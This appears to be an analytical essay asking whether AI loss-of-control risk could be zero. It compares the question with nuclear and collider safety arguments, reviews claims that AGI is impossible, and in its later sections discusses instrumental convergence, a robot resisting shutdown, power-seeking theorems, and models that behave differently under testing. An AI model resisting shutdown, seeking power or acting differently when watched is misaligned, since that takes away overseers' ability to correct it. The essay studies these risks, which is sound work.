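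Some people feared that a collision in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, would create a microscopic black hole. Giddings and Mangano (2008) responded in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* with a series of arguments, each meant to hold even if the earlier ones failed. Physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly. If it didn't, it would probably carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and these would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, where they have evidently done no harm.

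That left black holes that are both stable and uncharged, a combination Giddings and Mangano thought was probably contradictory. They examined it anyway, because the Earth's survival under cosmic rays doesn't show that such black holes are harmless. An uncharged black hole made by a cosmic ray would move so fast that it could pass straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay.

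Giddings and Mangano turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, dead stars dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. In the theories that allow such black holes, gravity behaves differently at very short distances, and the range of this difference affects how fast a black hole grows. If the range is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would not have time to grow significantly before the Sun died. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so no dangerous case remains. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars, and concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

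A more powerful machine needs a new analysis. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) re-examines the black-hole question for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. Bethe had likewise written that physicists would have to consider any improved bomb in detail before testing it.

### Castle Bravo

Eight years after the ignition report, scientists at Los Alamos got a dangerous calculation badly wrong. The hydrogen bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific on 1 March 1954, in a test called Castle Bravo, had a yield of 15 megatons. They had predicted five to six megatons according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, or six to seven according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

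The designers expected only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, the lighter lithium-6, to feed the reaction. They treated lithium-7, which made up most of the fuel, as inert. But neutrons from the explosion turned lithium-7 into helium and tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very energetically, according to The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People*. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose members died. According to the National Security Archive, the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that nuclear testing might account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on two nearby atolls.

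Ord and colleagues point out that the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy. The yield was roughly two and a half times the prediction. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy from nitrogen fusion by that much, their safety factor of 1.6 would have fallen below 1. An error of that size would have made no practical difference at the temperatures bombs actually produce in air, because the margin there was enormous.

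### The chance that the argument is wrong

A calculation of risk gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to include the chance that it isn't. If a catastrophe happens, then either the argument was sound and the unlikely event occurred anyway, or the argument was flawed. Exactly one of these must be true, so their probabilities add up to the total:

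total risk = (risk if the argument is sound × chance it is sound) + (risk if it is flawed × chance it is flawed)

If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, this is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 100 chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then:

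(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.01 × 0.001) ≈ 0.00001

The total risk is one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the report's estimate of one in a billion. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the report's estimate barely reduces the total. Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). If the other two numbers stayed the same, replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰, or with zero, would still leave a total risk of one in 100,000.

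A one in 1,000 chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Errors can occur in the theory, the model or the calculations. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because his theory left out radioactive heating, which was still unknown. The Castle Bravo prediction relied on an adequate theory but an inadequate model. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. The analysis of strangelets at RHIC took about 30 steps, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake.

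The last two numbers in the formula are guesses, because nobody has a record of how often arguments that the world is safe turn out to be flawed, or how often catastrophe follows when they are. Leaving out the chance of a flaw is also a guess, because it treats that chance as zero. Even rough numbers can expose overconfidence. If an argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw must be no more than about one in a million for the total risk to stay near one in a billion. Someone who believes the risk given a flaw is that low should be able to say why.

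When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the cosmic-ray argument, the risk still came out tiny, which suggests that a flaw in a collider safety case need not leave much danger. One in 100 may well be too high a guess for the chance of disaster if such a case is flawed. Other safety cases may have no second argument to fall back on. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies more generally by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned about its launch without large statistical trials to rely on. People who have to make a choice can't avoid imprecise and disputed probabilities, even if they choose to do nothing.

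When a risk estimate is already close to zero, doubt about the argument behind it can raise the estimate much more than lower it. One objection to the formula is that it would make even trivial acts seem dangerous, because nobody can be certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. This reply works for pencils but not for a technology that could plausibly cause a catastrophe.

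The best way to reduce the chance of a fatal flaw is to have several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the risk of catastrophe would then be one in 100, the flaws would add only one in 100 million to the total risk. Giddings and Mangano's series of arguments has this kind of strength, though arguments about the same black holes are unlikely to be completely independent.

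### What AI and society lack

The ignition and collider arguments were good because scientists knew the mechanism, bounded it using physical laws, compared it with a natural experiment and found a large safety margin, and because others could check the work independently. Anyone arguing that humanity cannot lose control has much less to support the claim.

Air consists of only a few elements, so physicists could go through the possible reactions and concentrate on the most dangerous. They still worried that they had missed one, and at Castle Bravo their colleagues did miss one. Nobody has a comparably short list of the ways humanity could lose control. Some of those ways depend on what AI systems do, and others on how governments, companies and voters respond to them.

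A nuclear fire in the air can spread only if it gains energy at least as fast as it loses it. No known law sets a similar condition on how much power an AI system can acquire, or on how many decisions people will hand over to it. Physics does limit what computers can do, but nobody has shown that the limits are low enough to keep people in control. After explaining why bombs would not ignite the air or the sea, Bethe warned of "an immeasurably greater danger" that people would fail to settle their differences before a nuclear war. That danger depended on what governments would decide, which he could not calculate.

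There is also no natural experiment like the one cosmic rays provide. Astronomers know of no other civilisation that has built machines more capable than itself, so nobody can check how many kept control of them. Companies and armies are sometimes powerful and hard to control, but they consist of people, who get tired and can refuse orders.

In the ignition case, scientists could express the margin as a number. The safety factor came close to 1 only at temperatures roughly 100,000 times higher than that of the air around a bomb. Bengio and colleagues judge that current AI systems cannot yet cause a loss of control, which implies some margin, but there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The margin also shrinks as systems become more capable, much as it shrank when bombs grew larger.

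Independent checking is the easiest of these advantages for AI developers to copy. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, a paper from 2000, called for a devil's advocate to look for flaws in the case for safety, and outsiders can do the same for AI. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge it, which is a fair point about the LHC, since Mangano worked at CERN, which runs it. The Oak Ridge physicists who measured nitrogen fusion may have been unusually impartial because, for security reasons, nobody told them directly why the data mattered. Nitrogen was also easier to test than AI, because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, and a safety result for one model may not apply to the next, whereas the Oak Ridge measurements apply to all nitrogen.

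## Whether machines able to take control are impossible

If machines powerful enough to take control could never exist, nobody would need to predict how they would behave or how governments would respond to them. Proof of that would do for AI roughly what the ignition report did for nitrogen. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), by the AI entrepreneur Landgrebe and the philosopher Smith, is the most explicit attempt. It defends the argument of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, that AGI is mathematically impossible. If they are right, nobody can build the superintelligent machines that some people fear will wipe out humanity.

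### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith start by contrasting logic systems with complex systems. Explicit equations can capture the behaviour of a logic system, such as a pendulum clock. A complex system, such as the weather, an economy or a living body, keeps changing its parts and the ways they interact, draws energy from outside, and has no fixed boundary with its surroundings. The argument then goes as follows:

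1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
2. A computer can only run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Therefore no computer program can reproduce the behaviour that human intelligence produces.

Faster computers wouldn't help, because they would only run an inadequate model more quickly. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supports the third step with an example. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans* but still can't model its behaviour, and a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

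One reply is that modern AI systems learn from data, so nobody writes a model of intelligence into them. Landgrebe and Smith answer that learning can't produce an adequate model either, because human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic.

### Ergodicity and learning

A process is ergodic if the average over time in a single case equals the average across all possible cases. Rolling a die is ergodic. Somebody who rolls it a million times will get an average of about 3.5, and so will a million people who roll it once each. If X(t) is the quantity at time t, and E[X] is its average across cases, then for an ergodic process:

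lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble from Ole Peters's work on economics. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round. If players start with $100, the expected result after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but the typical player ends up with 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for most of the average. Someone who knew only that average would badly misjudge what would happen to any one player.

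The connection with AI lies in how a system learns. During training, a program adjusts the system to reduce its average error on n past examples:

R̂ₙ(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f(xᵢ) is the system's answer to example i, yᵢ is the right answer, and ℓ measures the difference between them. This average predicts future errors well only if future examples come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of case in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations that no sample of the past represents. Very good results in training and testing therefore don't guarantee that a system will do well afterwards.

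The gamble doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It is non-ergodic, but its rules never change, so a program could learn the two multipliers from a few hundred rounds, work out both averages and advise the player to stop. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. A process can therefore be non-ergodic and still be learnable. Their argument also depends on the rules behind human life changing in ways no machine could ever learn, and the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish that.

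The lack of a guarantee also doesn't show that a system will fail. A newly qualified driver has no guarantee that next winter's roads will resemble the ones she learned on, but she will probably get home. Landgrebe and Smith write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, who think the brain is purely physical. So at least one kind of physical object copes with a non-ergodic world, and evolution produced it without a mathematical model of it. Perhaps engineers could produce another by training. Landgrebe and Smith reply that training also produces a mathematical model, though a huge and implicit one, and that no such model can capture a complex system as a whole. The point in dispute is whether it needs to capture the whole system.

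### Copying a brain and matching one

The philosopher Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, thinks the argument confuses two meanings of "emulate". Meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do, even though they can't build one that predicts to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Likewise, people may never manage to copy a particular brain into a computer, in which case nobody could live forever as software. But AGI would only need human-level intelligence, and it wouldn't have to resemble any particular person.

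Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument requires. People survive hurricanes without fully understanding them, by relying on rough forecasts, the best of which come from computer models. If rough approximations are enough for people to cope, they may be enough for a machine too. If they aren't, then people don't really cope with such systems, and a machine could match them without coping either.

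A defender of the argument could instead claim that intelligence requires a system as complex as the brain, whatever that system models. Simon replies that digital systems can be complex too. A neural network changes constantly during training, often gets stuck in one of many possible states, and can end up in a quite different state after a small change at the start. He agrees that current AI systems are limited and considers it an open question how much human intelligence depends on the brain's complexity. Simon writes "I am still afraid" at the end of his review of the book, which is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear".

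### Two arguments that AGI is possible

Some of their opponents go further and argue that AGI must be possible in principle. One argument relies on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy over a bounded range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is a function from situations to responses, some network can produce it.

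Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. The theorems show that a suitable network exists, but not that training will find it. The theorems also cover only a bounded range of inputs, whereas new ones keep arising in life. Finally, they assume that there is a fixed function to approximate, and human behaviour may not be one. The first answer is enough to defeat the argument, because nobody can use a network they cannot find.

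The other argument comes from physics and relies on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so a computer could simulate it, though it might have to be a quantum computer. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could apply it to a brain. The simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. It would also need to include the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information.

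They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one brain's history and wouldn't predict an open environment. This last point is weak, because a real brain can also predict an open environment only roughly, and a perfect simulation of an intelligent brain would presumably be as intelligent as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that neither argument proves AGI is possible, but this doesn't make it impossible. They also concede a good deal to Deutsch, since they claim only that people can't obtain a complex system's equations and starting state, not that the system would be uncomputable if people knew them. By the end of the paper they are defending the "in-practice unobtainability" of the necessary models. That is a prediction about what engineers will manage to do, and it could be wrong, as other predictions about engineering have been.

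*Your Book Review* leaves open whether computers can produce general intelligence and whether some future mathematics could fully model complex systems. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disagrees with the book, arguing that it is natural to presume that algorithms with general intelligence exist unless some deeper obstacle rules them out in principle. This presumption is unproven, but the burden of proof falls only on someone who claims that the risk is zero.

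### The Ingenia theorem

A group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have such a proof, at least for AI that learns from data (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). They accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation, so an algorithm that behaves like a human exists, but they argue that finding it by machine learning would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

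They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw perfect examples of situations and of how people behave in them. Any learning method is available at no cost, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The goal is also very modest. Ingenia needs a program, small enough to fit in the available memory, that picks a human-like response slightly more often than chance would:

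Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

A(s) is the program's response to situation s, Bₛ is the set of responses that a human might give, and B is the set of all possible responses. The number n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is a small margin that mustn't shrink too fast as n grows. If a human might give two of ten possible responses, a random guess would be right 20% of the time, and the program would have to do a little better. Ingenia's method only needs a non-negligible chance of success.

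The Ingenia theorem states that this task is intractable. A method is tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The time an intractable task requires can grow so quickly that realistic cases are impractical to solve even when small ones are manageable. For instance, if the time doubled with each extra unit of complexity, a situation of complexity 100 would take about 10³⁰ times as long as one of complexity 0.

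The proof relies on an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given data and must determine whether a short program can predict the data perfectly or no short program can do appreciably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already proved that this puzzle is intractable. If Ingenia had a tractable learning method, the solver could run it several times on the puzzle's data and test the resulting programs on fresh examples. If the best program did better than guessing, the data would be predictable, and otherwise they almost certainly would not be. The method would therefore solve a puzzle that no tractable method can solve, so it can't exist.

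Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built within the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human until somebody tests it rigorously. Steady improvement does not change their view, because they think the remaining errors will always be enormous.

### What the theorem leaves out

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) found a gap in this proof. The proof uses the symbol 𝒟 for two different sources of data. When Ingenia is learning, 𝒟 is the distribution of human behaviour. In the puzzle, 𝒟 can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on the puzzle's data, in which case it wouldn't solve the puzzle and there would be no contradiction.

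The proof shows only that no tractable method can learn from every such source, which was already well known. For instance, a cryptographic function can scramble its inputs so thoroughly that nobody can learn to predict the results. But people don't behave like cryptographic functions, so the proof doesn't rule out a tractable method that learns from people.

Guerzhoy shows that the proof would apply unchanged if human behaviour were replaced with the pictures and labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. Learning to classify these pictures would then be intractable too, but neural networks have learned to do it. The same proof would rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones, which is easy. So either the mathematics contains an error or it doesn't describe the problem that van Rooij and colleagues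 wanted to solve.

Real data have structure that a learning system can use. For example, someone predicting human chess moves can ignore illegal ones. Networks designed for images start with assumptions, called inductive biases, that suit natural pictures. To repair the proof, someone would have to describe human behaviour precisely enough to show that no learning system could have suitable biases, and nobody has done so. Guerzhoy claims to have shown only that the theorem doesn't rule out human-like AI, not that such AI is feasible. His reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem.

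*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) raises a further difficulty for arguments of this kind. If the Earth is a physical system, a physical process has already produced organisms with human-level language. If no tractable process can do that, humanity exists by almost unbelievable luck. The alternative to accepting such luck is to drop the assumption that P ≠ NP, on which most claims of intractability rest. This assumption means, roughly, that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but arguments that depend on it can be no more certain than the assumption itself.

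Intractability can also be less of an obstacle in practice than it sounds. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing have delivered most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, without breaking the codes that protect secrets. This is possible because a problem can be intractable in its worst cases but manageable in the cases people care about.

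Even a sound version of the Ingenia theorem wouldn't show that the risk is zero. The theorem concerns machines that behave like people, but a machine can defeat people without behaving like them, as chess programs have shown. Van Rooij and colleagues also call human-like AI astronomically unlikely in the next few decades, rather than impossible in principle. If the theorem worked, that would be a good reason to treat the risk from such AI as negligible for that period.

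### Gödel's theorem

An older argument comes from mathematical logic. The philosopher J. R. Lucas published it in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed it. A sympathetic account, *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), sets it out in steps. Kurt Gödel proved that if a set of rules for arithmetic is sound and a computer can list its consequences, some true statement can't be proved from those rules. If the human mind is equivalent to a machine that follows such rules, there is a true statement that the machine can't prove. But humans can see that the statement is true, so the mind isn't equivalent to the machine.

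Humans can see that the statement is true only if they know that the rules are sound. Nobody could know this about rules complicated enough to describe a whole mind, and people contradict themselves often enough to make the soundness of such rules doubtful. A machine can also prove that if its rules are consistent, then the statement is true, which is about all that people can prove. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about minds, a machine could take over a power grid without being able to prove every truth of arithmetic.

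### What AI could do in 2026

If AGI is impossible, AI systems should reach a limit somewhere. Their scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare them, have risen quickly, but Landgrebe and Smith think these scores mean little. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on this test. It had reviewed 138 problems that a strong model couldn't solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests they had seen the answers in training. Leading models at first scored only about 23% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder test designed to avoid such leaks.

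These are good reasons to distrust the scores. Leaked answers make a system look better than it is, but some of the flawed tests rejected working solutions, which made it look worse. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad benchmarks can't show that AGI is impossible. But they predict that if people keep making new tests and keep them out of training, machines will fail because they can't cope with anything missing from their training material.

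Unsolved mathematics problems can test this prediction, because nobody has an answer to leak. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is extremely hard. In *The Mathocalypse*, published that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later in October, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and described it in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

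Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean accepts a proof only if the logic is right, which also removes another of Landgrebe and Smith's worries, that judges favour answers that are long or sound authoritative.

The proofs refute the idea that AI systems can only repeat or lightly rearrange answers from their training data, but not the argument about complex systems. Mathematics has fixed rules, so Landgrebe and Smith would expect computers to do best there. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics. In both fields, computers can easily check answers, so developers can automatically reward a system for correct ones. Progress may be slower where answers are harder to check.

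METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure progress on longer and messier work. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled human. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks. It estimates that horizons double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Leaked answers probably don't explain this, because METR had added new tasks.

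The exact horizon lengths are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. At the rate of progress METR found, an error of that size would change the date on which models reach a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time itself.

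Results on tasks that require judgement give Landgrebe and Smith more support. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

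This weakness is to be expected if AGI is impossible, but also if developers have simply found it easier to train systems on work that computers can mark. Under the first explanation, but not the second, models' judgement should stop improving somewhere below the human level. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are still getting better at tasks that are hard to score, so they don't seem to have reached that point yet. However, a 27-hour horizon doesn't show that a model could run a company for 27 hours, let alone a country. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and most people wouldn't leave a model unsupervised if it failed half the time.

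### Whether people would keep control without AGI

Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right and nobody ever builds AGI, a machine might still be better than people at the particular things that matter for control. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* describes a world in which machines never surpass humans in general, because for every activity where machines dominate, such as chess, there is another where humans dominate. That world might still be unsafe if machines were far better at breaking into computers, planning military operations and persuading voters, even though people were still better at judging philosophical arguments.

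Systems with obvious weaknesses can already do some of what taking control would require. In July 2026, models broke into other organisations' computers, though nobody had shown that their generation was AGI. AI may also be able to speed up its own development despite poor judgement. Newsroom America mentions an earlier, heavily redacted METR study that claimed AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

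Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, also argue that machines will never have a will or consciousness, because nobody can model these mathematically. They may be right, but a computer worm has no will and can still spread to thousands of machines whose owners want to be rid of it. An AI system might likewise keep pursuing a goal long after the person who set it has changed their mind.

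A machine also doesn't have to be very capable to cause trouble. Landgrebe and Smith complain that code written by AI contains many errors and too often leads to outages, citing the Amazon outages of March 2026. They present this as evidence of how limited AI is, but it is also evidence that people install systems they can't rely on. Some of those people may later find that they can't do without them.

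According to *Your Book Review*, Landgrebe and Smith expect narrow AI, which handles particular kinds of task, to transform people's lives. The reviewer points out that chains of automated decisions too fast for people to follow don't require AGI, a machine that could match a human at everything. Neither would a passive loss of control or a failure of complex technology. If AGI is impossible, that rules out some ways of losing control, perhaps including the most frightening ones, but others remain possible.

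### If nobody can model complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's argument also makes it harder to show that the remaining AI systems are safe. They distrust benchmarks partly because a benchmark is a fixed sample, and good results on it don't guarantee good performance when conditions change. Safety tests are fixed samples too, so anyone who dismisses evidence of AI capabilities for this reason can't consistently rely on safety tests to show that a system will behave well in new situations.

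*Your Book Review* suggests that the book's argument counts more against guarantees of AI safety than against AI itself. People often build complex systems they don't understand, and on this reading, intelligent machines will always be too complex to prove safe. That may be too pessimistic, because engineers can sometimes guarantee one property of a system without modelling everything it does, for example by making it physically unable to reach a network. But such a guarantee covers only that property, and a risk of strictly zero would require guarantees against every way of losing control.

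The Ingenia theorem raises a similar problem. In *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering*, Federico Adolfi, who helped write the theorem, also examines whether people can work out how neural networks operate. Many researchers hope this understanding would make AI safer. If proofs of intractability settled what people can do in practice, they could rule out understanding AI systems as well as building them. Guerzhoy's objection ought to apply here too, since a task may be intractable for some conceivable network but manageable for the networks people use. But then such proofs are no longer a reason to think that AGI will never arrive.

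None of this makes Landgrebe and Smith's position strictly self-contradictory. Physicists can rule out a perpetual motion machine without tracking every molecule in it, and someone could conceivably know that AGI is impossible without being able to predict anything else about society. But for the risk to be strictly zero, it must also be true that a society full of narrower AI systems will never lose control of its future. That is a prediction about how a complex system will behave for as long as it exists, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no model can reliably make such predictions.

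## Whether AI systems can be relied on never to act against human control

The risk of AI taking control would be zero if no AI system ever tried to, even if people can build systems able to do it. This argument requires that no capable AI system, from any developer, will ever act to undermine human control. The claim concerns only propensity, one of the three factors behind the risk of losing control over AI, so it has to hold however capable the systems become and however much access people give them.

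A system acts against human control if it bypasses limits people have set, deceives the people responsible for it or resists correction, whatever the reason. The claim is very broad because "any" and "ever" cover systems built by careless or malicious developers and systems that nobody has designed yet.

### No drive unless somebody builds one in

The best-known defence of the claim that AI systems will never act against human control comes from Yann LeCun, although he states it less absolutely. In a 2019 essay for Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to survive and dominate. Evolution gave animals that drive because those without it left fewer descendants. AI systems didn't evolve that way, so a machine could be extremely intelligent and not care whether it continued to exist, just as a chess program can beat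 any human but does nothing to stop somebody closing it.

LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring a survival drive. But his conclusion holds only if nobody builds one in, and for decades people have written computer viruses that hide to avoid removal. An army might well want drones that protect themselves. Developers could also create such a tendency by accident, since they train modern AI systems rather than writing their behaviour line by line. Training, like evolution, is a kind of selection, though it mostly favours finishing tasks over surviving.

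A different defence is that AI systems may not pursue goals very hard. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) compares a thermostat with a utility maximiser, which always does whatever best serves one consistent set of preferences. A utility maximiser with the goal of keeping a room at 68 degrees might upgrade the house, pay for research, influence the surrounding culture and build a mining empire. An ordinary thermostat also pushes the room towards 68 degrees but does none of these things.

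Grace thinks many useful AI systems could stay near the thermostat's end of the range. She calls them "weak pseudo-agents", meaning that they make some outcome more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. For example, an engineer might use a huge number of if-then rules to build a robot that tidies a house. The robot would not tend to look for strange ways of tidying, or to redesign itself to tidy better.

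Companies may prefer systems like this because they want AI that achieves the goals they set without doing so much damage that it isn't worth having. Grace notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Some people expect AI systems to turn into maximisers, because a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them consistent. Grace doubts that this always works. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. She guesses that such failures are rarer than improvements, but isn't sure.

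These are good reasons not to assume that AI will be dangerous. But Grace presents them as gaps in the case for expecting disaster, and says someone may be able to fill them. Even her reassuring scenario includes a few systems at least as goal-directed as humans. She also expects companies to build systems with more agency than is good for society, because other people will bear some of the harm. Her argument may justify a much lower estimate of the risk, but not an estimate of zero.

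### Instrumental convergence

The main argument against LeCun is that even a machine without a survival drive would have a reason to survive. Whatever its goal is, it will probably be more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, has more resources and stops people from interfering. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012, meaning that machines with very different goals would end up seeking the same things as means to those goals.

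In a public exchange in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued to LeCun that a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. LeCun replied that the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and that engineers would have to be very foolish to leave safeguards out of a powerful machine's goals.

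Grace similarly argues that a machine would need goals that extend well into the future before it had much reason to gather power. For example, someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of them shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess training.

Whether a machine would seize resources also depends on how likely it is to succeed. Nearly everybody could use more money, but few people rob banks, because most would probably get caught and there are easier ways to get money. A machine that expected people to stop it might likewise do better by cooperating. So instrumental convergence gives a machine a reason to resist people, but other reasons may outweigh it. The risk would be zero only if they outweighed it in every machine, including one strong enough to expect to win.

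### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues expressed part of this argument mathematically. They studied reward functions in reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from rewards. A reward function is the rule that sets how much reward each situation earns. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, summarises the Turner team's finding that, for most reward functions, the optimal behaviour is to seek power by keeping a range of options available.

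Suppose, for example, that a machine can either switch itself off, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and then choose among three other permanent outcomes. Each of the four outcomes has a random reward between 0 and 1. The best outcome is equally likely to be any of the four, so the machine does best by staying on in three cases out of four, even though nobody has given it a goal of surviving. If staying on led to 999 outcomes instead of three, it would do best by staying on 99.9% of the time.

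Turner and colleagues define the power of a situation s roughly as how well an optimal machine could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the situation now, and V*(s) is the total reward from now on under the best possible plan. The number γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction at the front converts the total into an amount per step. In the example, being off has a power of 0.5, the average of one random reward, and being on has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

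The theorems extend this to larger environments that have certain symmetries. Roughly, if one action leaves open a copy of every option that another does, plus others, the first action is optimal for most reward functions. The results about avoiding shutdown also assume that the machine gives later rewards nearly as much weight as immediate ones.

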